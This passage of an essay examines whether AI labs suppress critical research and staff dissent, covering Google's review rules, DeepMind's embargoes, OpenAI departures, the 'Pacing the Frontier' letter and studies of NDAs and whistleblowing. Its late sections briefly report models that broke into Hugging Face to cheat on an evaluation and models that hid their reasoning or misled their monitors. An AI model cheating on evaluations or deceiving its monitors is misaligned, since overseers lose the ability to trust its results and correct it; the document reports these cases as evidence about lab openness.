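Three weeks after Gebru's exit, Reuters reported that Google had added a further round of review in June 2020. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reprints the full report. Internal webpages told researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on any of dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Google already had a standard review for problems such as disclosure of trade secrets, so the new one presumably had another purpose. One of the webpages referred to "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

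Reuters found that Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in three papers. Google handled each paper differently.

The first was about recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on services like YouTube. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The researchers also removed every reference to Google products.

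According to one source, a paper on understanding foreign languages softened a remark about mistakes by Google Translate after reviewers asked for the change. The published version still mentioned that part of the method was to fix inaccurate translations.

The published version of the last paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 e-mails. A person familiar with the matter said the draft had also explained how this might break copyright or European privacy law, and that the authors removed the explanation after the reviews.

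Only the edits to the recommender paper seem to have changed a conclusion. This is the best-documented case of editing at any of the labs, because Reuters saw the draft. But Reuters quoted only phrases from it, so a reader can't tell how much of the criticism survived elsewhere in the paper without comparing the complete texts. The deletion from the Harry Potter paper is easier to defend, because few companies would let engineers publish an opinion that their products may be illegal. The deletion still kept a legal risk from readers who might not have thought of it themselves.

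The recommender paper, *What are you optimizing for? Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values*, is also the one most closely related to alignment. A recommender that maximizes clicks at its users' expense is a simple example of misalignment, but the paper was not about losing control of advanced AI.

Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three altered papers that Reuters found would be a small share of that, but there may have been others. Mitchell was one of four staff researchers who believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm.

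Early in 2021 Google conceded that its rules for reviewing research on sensitive topics were unclear, but not that it had censored anyone. Dean told staff that the review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani said that people at Google needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research, according to a recording described in ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*.

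### DeepMind's tighter rules

DeepMind, which does most of Google's advanced AI research, had a reputation for publishing freely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had become more restrictive. Researchers now needed several approvals to publish, and some papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Nolan (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the embargo applied to strategically sensitive work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere.

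Most of this is ordinary protection of trade secrets. Google researchers invented and published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and competitors built products on it before Google did. After that, Google has an obvious reason to wait six months before publishing its next good idea.

Trade secrets do not explain everything the researchers described, however. They said that DeepMind had also held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A poor result for a model already on the market gives competitors little, since they can test the model themselves. But the researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company that only wanted to look good would have been glad to publish. Perhaps DeepMind's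 managers wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or were cautious about anything that might attract attention.

The Financial Times relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules very likely exist, since all seven described the same ones and DeepMind did not deny them. The claim about unflattering results is weaker, because no draft, refusal or policy text has become public. That claim is also about product performance, so it bears on alignment only if the weaknesses included unsafe behaviour.

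DeepMind's publication rules may have led some staff to leave. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where AI researchers work, found that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have contributed to the drop. Current and former staff gave Nolan several other reasons, including better-paid offers and low morale, so the figures are weak evidence about the effects of publication review.

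DeepMind's safety researchers, at least, can still say inconvenient things under its name. In September 2026 Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays by people who are not expected to agree. In one of the first four, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of DeepMind's safety staff discussed new model designs that make the most powerful systems harder to monitor. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* reports that they suggested a possible remedy, limiting how much computation a model can do in sequence without leaving readable reasoning. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI had campaigned on the same subject, and such a limit could make Google's own models less capable. However, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is the institute's managing editor, so the company still decides what appears there.

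### Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI

Miles Brundage ran OpenAI's policy research and later advised its leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence. When he left in October 2024, after six years, he gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he could not publish on everything he thought important.

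He avoided calling this censorship. He thought it reasonable for companies to impose some limits, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, though he had not always agreed with its position. But he said "the constraints have become too much" for him. Among other reasons, he also left because he wanted to be less biased and to have time for research that he thought would carry more weight from outside the industry.

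Brundage's post is a signed, first-hand account by someone who knew the rules better than almost anyone. He was still employed at OpenAI when he wrote it, and in it he said that no leading lab, including OpenAI, was ready for artificial general intelligence. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. OpenAI's review therefore seems to have burdened his work without preventing him from stating an unwelcome conclusion, at least in the week he left. He did not name a paper that the company had refused or altered, and his subject was AI policy, which includes safety regulation but little technical alignment research.

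### OpenAI's economists

Brundage mentioned that a team of economists, until recently part of his own team, was moving under OpenAI's new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. A more serious accusation, made a little over a year later, concerned that team.

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about releasing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses, and that at least two employees had left over it, including Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that September. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, citing WIRED, says that Chatterji, who led the research team, answered to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for political damage control. Chatterji's team had recently announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

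The main evidence is a farewell message that Cunningham sent to colleagues. Gizmodo reports that he thought the team was pretty much functioning as OpenAI's advocacy arm. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* says he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's version is milder, because a team can feel pressure to advocate without giving in to it. Both accounts rely on what WIRED's sources said about the message, and the full text is not public.

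OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of the team's work, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Even if so, the team could also have published fewer unwelcome findings, so the reply does not answer the accusation. But the accusation is hard to answer because it identifies no specific paper, finding or reviewer. Cunningham now works at METR, where his staff profile mentions his time at OpenAI but not why he left.

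AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, goes further and states as fact that OpenAI suppressed research on AI's negative economic effects. AIWI compiled its list of cases, which also includes Gebru's, from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate it. The list therefore adds no independent evidence to WIRED's report.

OpenAI still addresses the subject publicly. In April 2026, it posted a talk by one of its labour economists on AI and the labour market (*Event Replay*, 2026). It also supports visiting economists through a programme that it describes as promoting "bold, independent inquiry". But because OpenAI selects and supports these economists itself, the programme would be better evidence of openness if one of them published findings unwelcome to the company.

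The case is about jobs, not alignment, but it matters to alignment researchers because of who was in charge. If a research team reports to the executive responsible for the company's political interests, staff may learn which results are welcome even if no reviewer changes their papers.

### How to tell suppression from editing

Successive drafts are the best evidence about a single paper, as the recommender case showed. A reader can mark each change and ask whether it removed a secret, corrected a mistake or made the company look better. Reviewers' written reasons help explain the changes, especially if they predate the dispute. A request to "delete the batch size" needs a very different defence from a request to "sound less negative". If reviewers give their reasons only by telephone, or a lawyer marks them as privileged, outsiders will find it much harder to tell which kind of request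 was made.

Refusal rates are needed to tell whether a company treats criticism differently from praise, because a single paper cannot show this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab's researchers submit 160 papers favourable to its products and 40 unfavourable ones in a year. If the lab refuses 16 of the favourable papers and 12 of the unfavourable ones, its refusal rates are 10% and 30%.

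A threefold difference would be suspicious but not conclusive. Papers on how a model fails are more likely to contain instructions for making it fail, so we would expect more of them to be refused even under fair rules. A better comparison would cover only papers without dangerous detail, and would count delays and demands for changes as well as refusals. An outside panel could also read a sample of refused papers with the company's name removed and judge whether they were good enough to publish.

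Equal refusal rates would not rule out suppression either, because researchers who expect a refusal may stop submitting unwelcome papers or choose safer topics. Google's rule that staff should consult public relations before starting on a sensitive topic could have had this effect even if Google never rejected a draft.

No lab has published figures like these. For now, co-authors from outside the company may be the most practical check, since they see the drafts and have a different employer. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) interviewed two such co-authors, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had written a paper with senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They told her that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". They did not allege that anyone had censored the paper, but they could criticise the labs in the press without a lab's permission.

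### The bad news that labs do publish

AI labs regularly release findings that make them look bad, which suggests they don't suppress everything unfavourable. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI's technical report listed warning signs the company had missed. Shah and Dragan's essay, also from 2026, is another example, although it makes an argument about the whole industry rather than reporting a failure at Google.

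The Hugging Face report is weaker evidence of openness than it first appears, because the incident had a victim outside the company and OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret. However, OpenAI did not have to include the missed alert of 27 June, so that detail is better evidence of candour than the admission of the breach. The essay was voluntary, but a company does not lose sales because two researchers worry about future model designs.

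Alarming research can also benefit a lab. A paper on how dangerous advanced AI could become suggests that the company builds very powerful systems and takes the danger seriously. A paper showing that a current product's safeguards don't work has no such benefit, so it would be most useful to count findings of this kind that outsiders could not have made themselves.

More than two dozen sources told Axios about problems with unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK. The sources said some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If the sources are right, the companies have test results that show this. Readers may soon be able to compare the sources' descriptions with what the companies publish when they release those models.

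## How openly do staff disagree with their employers?

AI lab employees can voice at least some alarm. In 2026, more than a thousand of them signed a letter about the danger of moving too fast, most under their own names, and a senior researcher at Anthropic wrote that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

An employee's public statement of concern is weaker evidence of openness if her employer already agrees with it. An employee who repeats a worry that her chief executive has voiced in public risks very little, and even a lab that punished its critics would let her do it. Employees who publicly oppose something their managers are doing and keep their jobs are much better evidence.

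### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face breach, employees of several labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The full text is in thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, they want the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of development, which do not exist today. They do not criticise any company or ask anyone to slow down yet.

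akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list of signatories that evening. It had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Readers can look up the people who gave their names, but they have to trust the organisers about where the anonymous ones work.

Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, and the combined share was roughly 4%. Jasmine Wang's later guess of 8 to 10% for all the leading labs therefore looks too high. But LinkedIn totals are rough and include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among researchers was probably higher than 4%.

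Many of the signatories were leaders at their companies, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. The next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

At OpenAI and Anthropic, then, signing the letter meant agreeing with management. A lab would have let its staff sign whether it tolerated dissent or punished it, so the signatures are very weak evidence of how these two labs treat dissent. Some people who signed before publication may not have known that their company would endorse the letter, which would have made signing a little braver.

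Even with this support from leadership, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, while others may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers or disliked publicity.

The contrast with the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter is still large. All of its signatories then working at OpenAI stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, Daniel Kokotajlo explained in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). OpenAI may have become more tolerant since then. But the 2024 signatories wanted their own employers to give up powers over staff, while the 2026 signatories wanted a government to build something their employers also wanted.

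Signing was probably riskier at Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for discourse that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The 62 people from Meta on the first day's list had taken a position closer to the rivals' than to their own chief executive's. One of them, Mathieu Lariviere, ended his comment by saying that he did not speak for the company. thezvi noted that xAI, which had become part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from the letter. Its staff may have been afraid to sign, but they may also have been unworried or not been asked.

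### The comments under the letter

Seventy of the first day's signatories left public comments, and some went well beyond the agreed text. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" that the industry was trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon.

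These comments are better evidence of openness than the letter, because the companies had endorsed only the letter. But all three people were complaining about an industry-wide race, and none of them named a manager or a decision.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, accused the letter's drafters of "softpedaling". In the opening sentence, they admit only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares thought this a strange way to describe a field in which some experts put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others at more than 90%. thezvi partly agreed, but defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many people to sign. If he is right, we can't use the letter to judge how many employees hold the stronger view, because the drafters chose wording that people could sign without revealing whether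 they held it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He was 27 and had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

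His complaint was narrower than many of the headlines. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a race would eventually force the company to "skip steps in the oversight process".

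Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its shares vest only after six, so he gave up all of them. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, as he pointed out: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." (He still owned equity in OpenAI.) But he lost the shares because he left early, and would have lost them even if he had said nothing. His case shows that he was sincere, but not what Anthropic would have done if he had posted the same message and stayed.

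Two of his colleagues came close to testing that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that there was still no plan for aligning superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether the current work was leading to one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction but keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

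Hubinger risked little by giving the extinction figure, since Amodei himself warns about the dangers of AI. The remark about the plan is more impressive because it concerned Hubinger's own field at a named company, and Anthropic was then reportedly weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. There is no public report that Anthropic punished either man, so the episode is evidence that senior safety staff there can say very unwelcome things. A junior engineer with the same opinion might feel less secure in her job. Also, neither man opposed a particular release or training run.

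### David Robinson's essay

On 3 October, The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson. He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

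Robinson objected to OpenAI's general approach to danger, which is to release a system, see what goes wrong and strengthen the safeguards. He thought this "starts with unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up. He wanted labs to borrow from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers plan for failures in advance. He also wanted new science to show that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

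According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson felt he should have stayed at OpenAI and fought for a change of thinking, but the company moved so fast that this was next to impossible. In the passages that news outlets quoted, he did not accuse OpenAI of gagging him. But an employer can make dissent pointless without forbidding it, because if the next launch is always a few weeks away, there may never be a good time to argue about whether the whole method is wrong.

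The essay is also a sign of what changed after OpenAI dropped its exit agreements. Before May 2024, someone in Robinson's position would have had to choose between writing it and keeping his vested equity. In 2026 he published it within days of resigning. Former OpenAI staff can now strongly criticise the company, but Robinson, like Coxon, made his case publicly when he was leaving.

### Opposing a decision and staying

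Current employees much more rarely oppose a particular company decision in public, and too few cases are known to calculate how often this ends badly. Joshua Achiam feared for his career when he criticised OpenAI's subpoenas, but he stayed for another nine months. He left in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr, and no public evidence connects his departure with the criticism. Tomek Korbak also criticised OpenAI in public while he worked there. OpenAI later dismissed him, and he and the company disagree about the reasons.

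The dismissals of Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang then gave their colleagues something to object to, and former employees spoke up in the days that followed. Pamela Mishkin warned lab staff that they "can be fired any moment". Achiam, who had left by then, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information the three had supposedly mishandled mattered a great deal. thezvi observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented.

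OpenAI's staff post freely about human extinction, so their silence about three well-known colleagues is striking. It may be innocent, since most of them probably did not know what the investigators had found, and decent people hesitate to discuss a friend's dismissal in public. Still, one would also expect silence if staff felt free to criticise the race towards powerful AI but not their own managers' decisions. thezvi credits OpenAI for letting its staff post so much over the years, but argues that it can now reassure them only through actions that require real sacrifice, not by declaring support for open dialogue.

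### How far a safety researcher can go in an interview

In an online argument with critics of the labs, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that large companies let employees appear on podcasts or talk to journalists only if they trust them not to produce an embarrassing headline. According to the researcher, the press office often wants the right to edit a podcast before it goes out, and the hosts usually agree because they hope to interview other people from the same lab.

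Someone who breaks the unwritten rules will probably stop getting permission, perhaps after a warning. The researcher could imagine a company dismissing an employee who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to express inflammatory opinions that damaged its image, but even then dismissal was not certain. A single remark, or a post on an obscure blog, might have no consequences. Appearing in the media without permission is much more serious than writing something blunt on social media, even if the post spreads widely.

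The researcher thought this was reasonable, since such an employee would in effect be running an advocacy campaign on the side. Any large company that worries about its image behaves similarly, and DeepMind would do so even without the lifelong clause in its British contracts. Press officers are employed to prevent bad publicity and aren't asked to weigh it against the risk of extinction. The researcher therefore didn't think the media policy revealed much about how DeepMind makes safety decisions.

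One critic accepted that a company may object when its researchers spend two hours on a podcast attacking the industry. But a researcher might only mention in passing that the situation is crazy and that it would be better if everyone stopped. He thought a lab that withdrew permission over such a remark would be using its alignment researchers to reassure the public. Companies justify their risky work partly by pointing to alignment research, so an alignment researcher who sounds cheerful in public, and isn't allowed to sound otherwise, misleads people about the danger. He thought such a researcher should challenge the policy inside the company and consider leaving if the company keeps it. He noted that Hubinger apparently could say these things at Anthropic and keep his job.

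The two disagree mainly about whether an ordinary corporate rule becomes objectionable when the subject is this serious. By definition, a company that takes away someone's access to an audience because of her opinion is suppressing that opinion, even if the practice is common. How much harm this does depends on whether listeners know about the rule. The DeepMind researcher advised people to assume that anyone speaking for a large company is not saying everything they think, and regretted that some listeners would not.

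Employees can also be afraid to say things the rules allow. A former OpenAI and DeepMind employee in the same discussion recalled a dread of speaking publicly, especially at OpenAI, that often had no definite cause. At one point, they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI but were still scared of making someone angry enough to fire them.

### Money, access and loyalty

Fear of losing equity can keep people quiet even after a company says it does not intend to enforce their non-disparagement agreements. In a June 2024 interview for TIME's *Two Former OpenAI Employees On the Need for Whistleblower Protections*, William Saunders, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that by speaking he might lose access to "vested equity worth millions of dollars", even though OpenAI had already told him it did not intend to enforce his agreement. The essayist gwern, a harsh critic of OpenAI, writes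 that as of July 2025 the company had not given up its power to stop people from selling their vested equity, and an employee who believed this would have reason to be careful even without a threat.

Current staff have additional reasons to be careful. They may want a promotion or a place on the next important project. For safety researchers, the most valuable thing is often access to the models and to the people who decide what happens to them. The DeepMind researcher worried less about being dismissed, which would risk creating a martyr, than that senior managers would come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. A researcher who believes she is making the company safer from inside can therefore have an unselfish reason to keep quiet in public. But a researcher who is afraid to speak out can give herself the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive is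 the real one, and perhaps she can't either.

OpenAI's staff had reasons of both loyalty and money to sign the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Their friends were signing, and they had shares to protect. The few who held out would also have stood out to their colleagues, and to Altman when he returned days later. With "Pacing the Frontier", about 96% of staff at the three companies with the most signatories had not signed, so nobody could conclude anything from a missing name.

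Ilya Sutskever and Rosie Campbell later testified about why they signed the letter, and Tasha McCauley testified about phone calls to staff. They described fear for the company's future and heavy lobbying, but not threats of punishment. The letter is good evidence that staff wanted OpenAI to survive, but poor evidence of what they privately thought about Altman's honesty or his approach to safety.

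### Who joins and who stays

Some of the agreement inside a lab comes from who works there. Anthropic's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times that of Google DeepMind's. The example of Amodei and several co-founders may explain part of the gap. But Anthropic has always presented itself as the lab most worried about safety, and it presumably attracts applicants who share that worry.

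Departures also change the mix of opinion inside a lab. When Coxon and Robinson left, each lab lost someone who thought it was being reckless, so the average opinion of the remaining staff became slightly more favourable without anyone changing their mind. gwern claims that "careerists and spooks" replaced the people who left OpenAI. This is an insult, and he has no inside view of the company's hiring. But a weaker version of his claim is plausible, because people who join a lab after a series of public resignations over safety know about them and have decided to join anyway.

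Marks wrote that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This could be because senior people see more of the evidence. But they also tend to have joined earlier, when the field was small and full of people who worried about AI, and they may have been promoted partly because they shared their leaders' outlook. If sharing that outlook does help people get promoted, engineers who are less worried also have a reason to keep quiet.

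### Do some labs reward alarm?

Several powerful people think the industry encourages too much fear. Besides Zuckerberg's complaint about doom, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" after Amodei proposed slowing down frontier development. Huang said that if the experiments had really become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". Both men could be right, but their companies have a stake in the debate. Nvidia sells most of the chips the labs use, so it would lose money from a slowdown, and Meta competes with the companies Zuckerberg was criticising.

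Others are suspicious of the people who resign. ifanr collected some reactions to Robinson's essay, including a proposal that anyone who leaves an AI company over conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. A Hacker News commenter described such essays as the work of people who had made enough money in AI to say what they liked. The disclosure proposal is a good one, but the comment also supports the idea that money suppresses dissent. If people speak freely only once they are rich, their colleagues who are not yet rich are probably holding something back.

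It is harder to find out whether a lab punishes people for being too calm about AI. Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were fairly calm. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta expected that AI would most likely turn out well. Both still supported having the option to slow down. A better test of Anthropic's tolerance would be whether an employee could publicly call the talk of extinction nonsense without harming their career. Coxon, who is no optimist, said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead.

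However, lab culture can't fully explain the alarm, because researchers elsewhere share some of it. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers in general, who had no chief executive to please by sounding worried. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is more pessimistic than a direct comparison with these figures suggests, because it was for human extinction within a decade.

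## How can anyone tell whether staff are keeping quiet?

If a lab's staff never complain about safety, the lab may have little wrong with it, or the staff may be afraid to speak. Outsiders, and often the lab's own board, can't tell which from the lack of complaints. Economists who study corruption and harassment face the same problem, and some of their methods would also work on opinions about alignment.

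### How fear keeps a record clean

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models three players: someone in charge who wants to stop misconduct, a subordinate who may commit it, and a witness. At an AI lab, these could be the board, a manager who skips safety tests, and an engineer on his team. The board cannot verify what the engineer tells it, and the manager can threaten to punish her if the board steps in.

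Suppose the board investigates a manager whenever an employee complains about him, and never otherwise. The manager can then infer from any investigation that she complained, so he can threaten to end her career if one begins. If she believes him, she keeps quiet and he never has to carry out the threat. The board sees no complaints, investigations or retaliation. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the published version of the paper, concludes more generally that leaders who respond too readily to reports shut down reporting.

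The board can protect an engineer who complains by also investigating some teams where no one has complained, so that her manager can infer less from an investigation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board investigates 60% of teams with a complaint and a random 20% of the rest, and that the manager thinks there is a 10% chance his engineer has complained. Out of 100 such teams, the board would investigate 6 of the 10 with a complaint and 18 of the 90 without one. If his team is investigated, the manager should therefore put the chance that she complained at 6 in 24, or 25%. She also gives up less by complaining, because her team might be investigated even if she stayed silent.

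Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest, as a rule of thumb, getting witnesses to complain first and then stepping up enforcement without making each intervention more revealing. In the example, the board could start by investigating 30% of teams with complaints and 10% of the others, then double both figures once complaints come in. An investigation would still be three times as likely after a complaint, so the manager would learn no more from it than before about whether anyone had complained.

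Witnesses may also stay quiet because they are waiting for one another to speak. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, modelled a possible abuser with several potential victims. When the abuser's punishment would be large compared with what he gains, each victim becomes more willing to report if she expects the others to. Reports can then become almost worthless as evidence while abuse is still likely. One of their remedies is a smaller punishment. Similarly, if ten engineers on a safety team are each waiting for a colleague to speak first, their silence is hardly better evidence that all is well than the silence of one engineer.

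### Do clauses silence people if nobody enforces them?

There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind punished a former employee for breaking a non-disparagement clause, but the clauses may still have kept people quiet. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) mentions Pariss Athena, who talked on a podcast about the racism she had experienced at a large technology company. Almost immediately after the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down. She had forgotten that she was under an NDA and feared that the company would sue, although in this account the company had done nothing.

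A law review note, *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), argues that confidentiality agreements do harm even when companies don't enforce them. Sockin and colleagues tried to measure the effect using laws in three US states that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law took effect in January 2019 and covered old agreements as well as new ones. New Jersey's followed that March and covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Illinois's applied to new contracts from January 2020.

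For evidence of what employees were willing to say, they used about 3.65 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously from one star to five. The design makes three comparisons at once:

1. It compares reviews from before and after each law.
2. It compares the three states with the rest of the country, in case ratings were changing everywhere.
3. It compares industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are less so. The three states had also passed other measures against harassment, which may have improved workplaces in general, but a law about NDAs should matter most where many people have signed one. The share of workers with an NDA ran from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

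Sockin, Sojourner and Starr published the final results in 2026 in *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), the average rating fell by about 6% after the laws, mostly at firms that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the section on a firm's disadvantages and the same amount in the section on its advantages. They also hid less about themselves, which suggests they were less afraid.

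People had probably been holding back before the laws, even on an anonymous website, since laws that made misconduct harder to hide are unlikely to have made workplaces worse. Companies had sued Glassdoor more than 100 times to learn who wrote a review, but most of the suits failed, so the actual risk to any one reviewer must have been small.

In the 2022 draft, industries with more NDAs had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.61, so someone who looked only at the ratings could have concluded that NDAs go with contented staff. The change in the law was only part of the reason people spoke up. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effect on ratings to news coverage of NDAs around the time the laws passed, and they found a similar but temporary drop after the Harvey Weinstein scandal, more than a year before the laws passed.

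Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that firms affected by laws that weakened NDAs also got more news coverage than other firms, and that the coverage became more negative. The increase was concentrated among firms with large workforces and high media visibility, and Google has both. However, reviews and news stories miss private conversation. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* points out that employees with an NDA probably still share information by word of mouth. Researchers at rival labs may therefore know a good deal that the public does not.

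These laws freed people to describe unlawful conduct, but an engineer who thinks her lab's alignment plan will fail is usually not describing anything unlawful. The studies also measure what happened when a clause lost some of its legal force. They are less informative about clauses that never had any, which may be true of DeepMind's lifelong ban in some cases. Employees may still obey such clauses, because few know which ones a court would uphold.

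An experiment on noncompete clauses, which forbid working for competitors, offers some indirect evidence. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters on short-term contracts. Some of the contracts, chosen at random, contained a noncompete. Recruiters without one were more mobile. Few companies would bother to sue a freelancer over a short contract, so the wording itself presumably accounted for much of the difference. But all the contracts also contained an NDA, so the experiment cannot show the effect of removing one.

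In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, described how OpenAI's non-disparagement clause had affected her. She had signed the exit agreement and later learned from lawyers that it was probably unenforceable. As far as she could remember, fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions, and she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she thought signing had probably influenced her somewhat, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that labs would trust her with confidential information. An unenforceable clause may therefore have more effect on people who care about keeping agreements, and outside evaluators have a professional reason to care.

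### What the canary list showed

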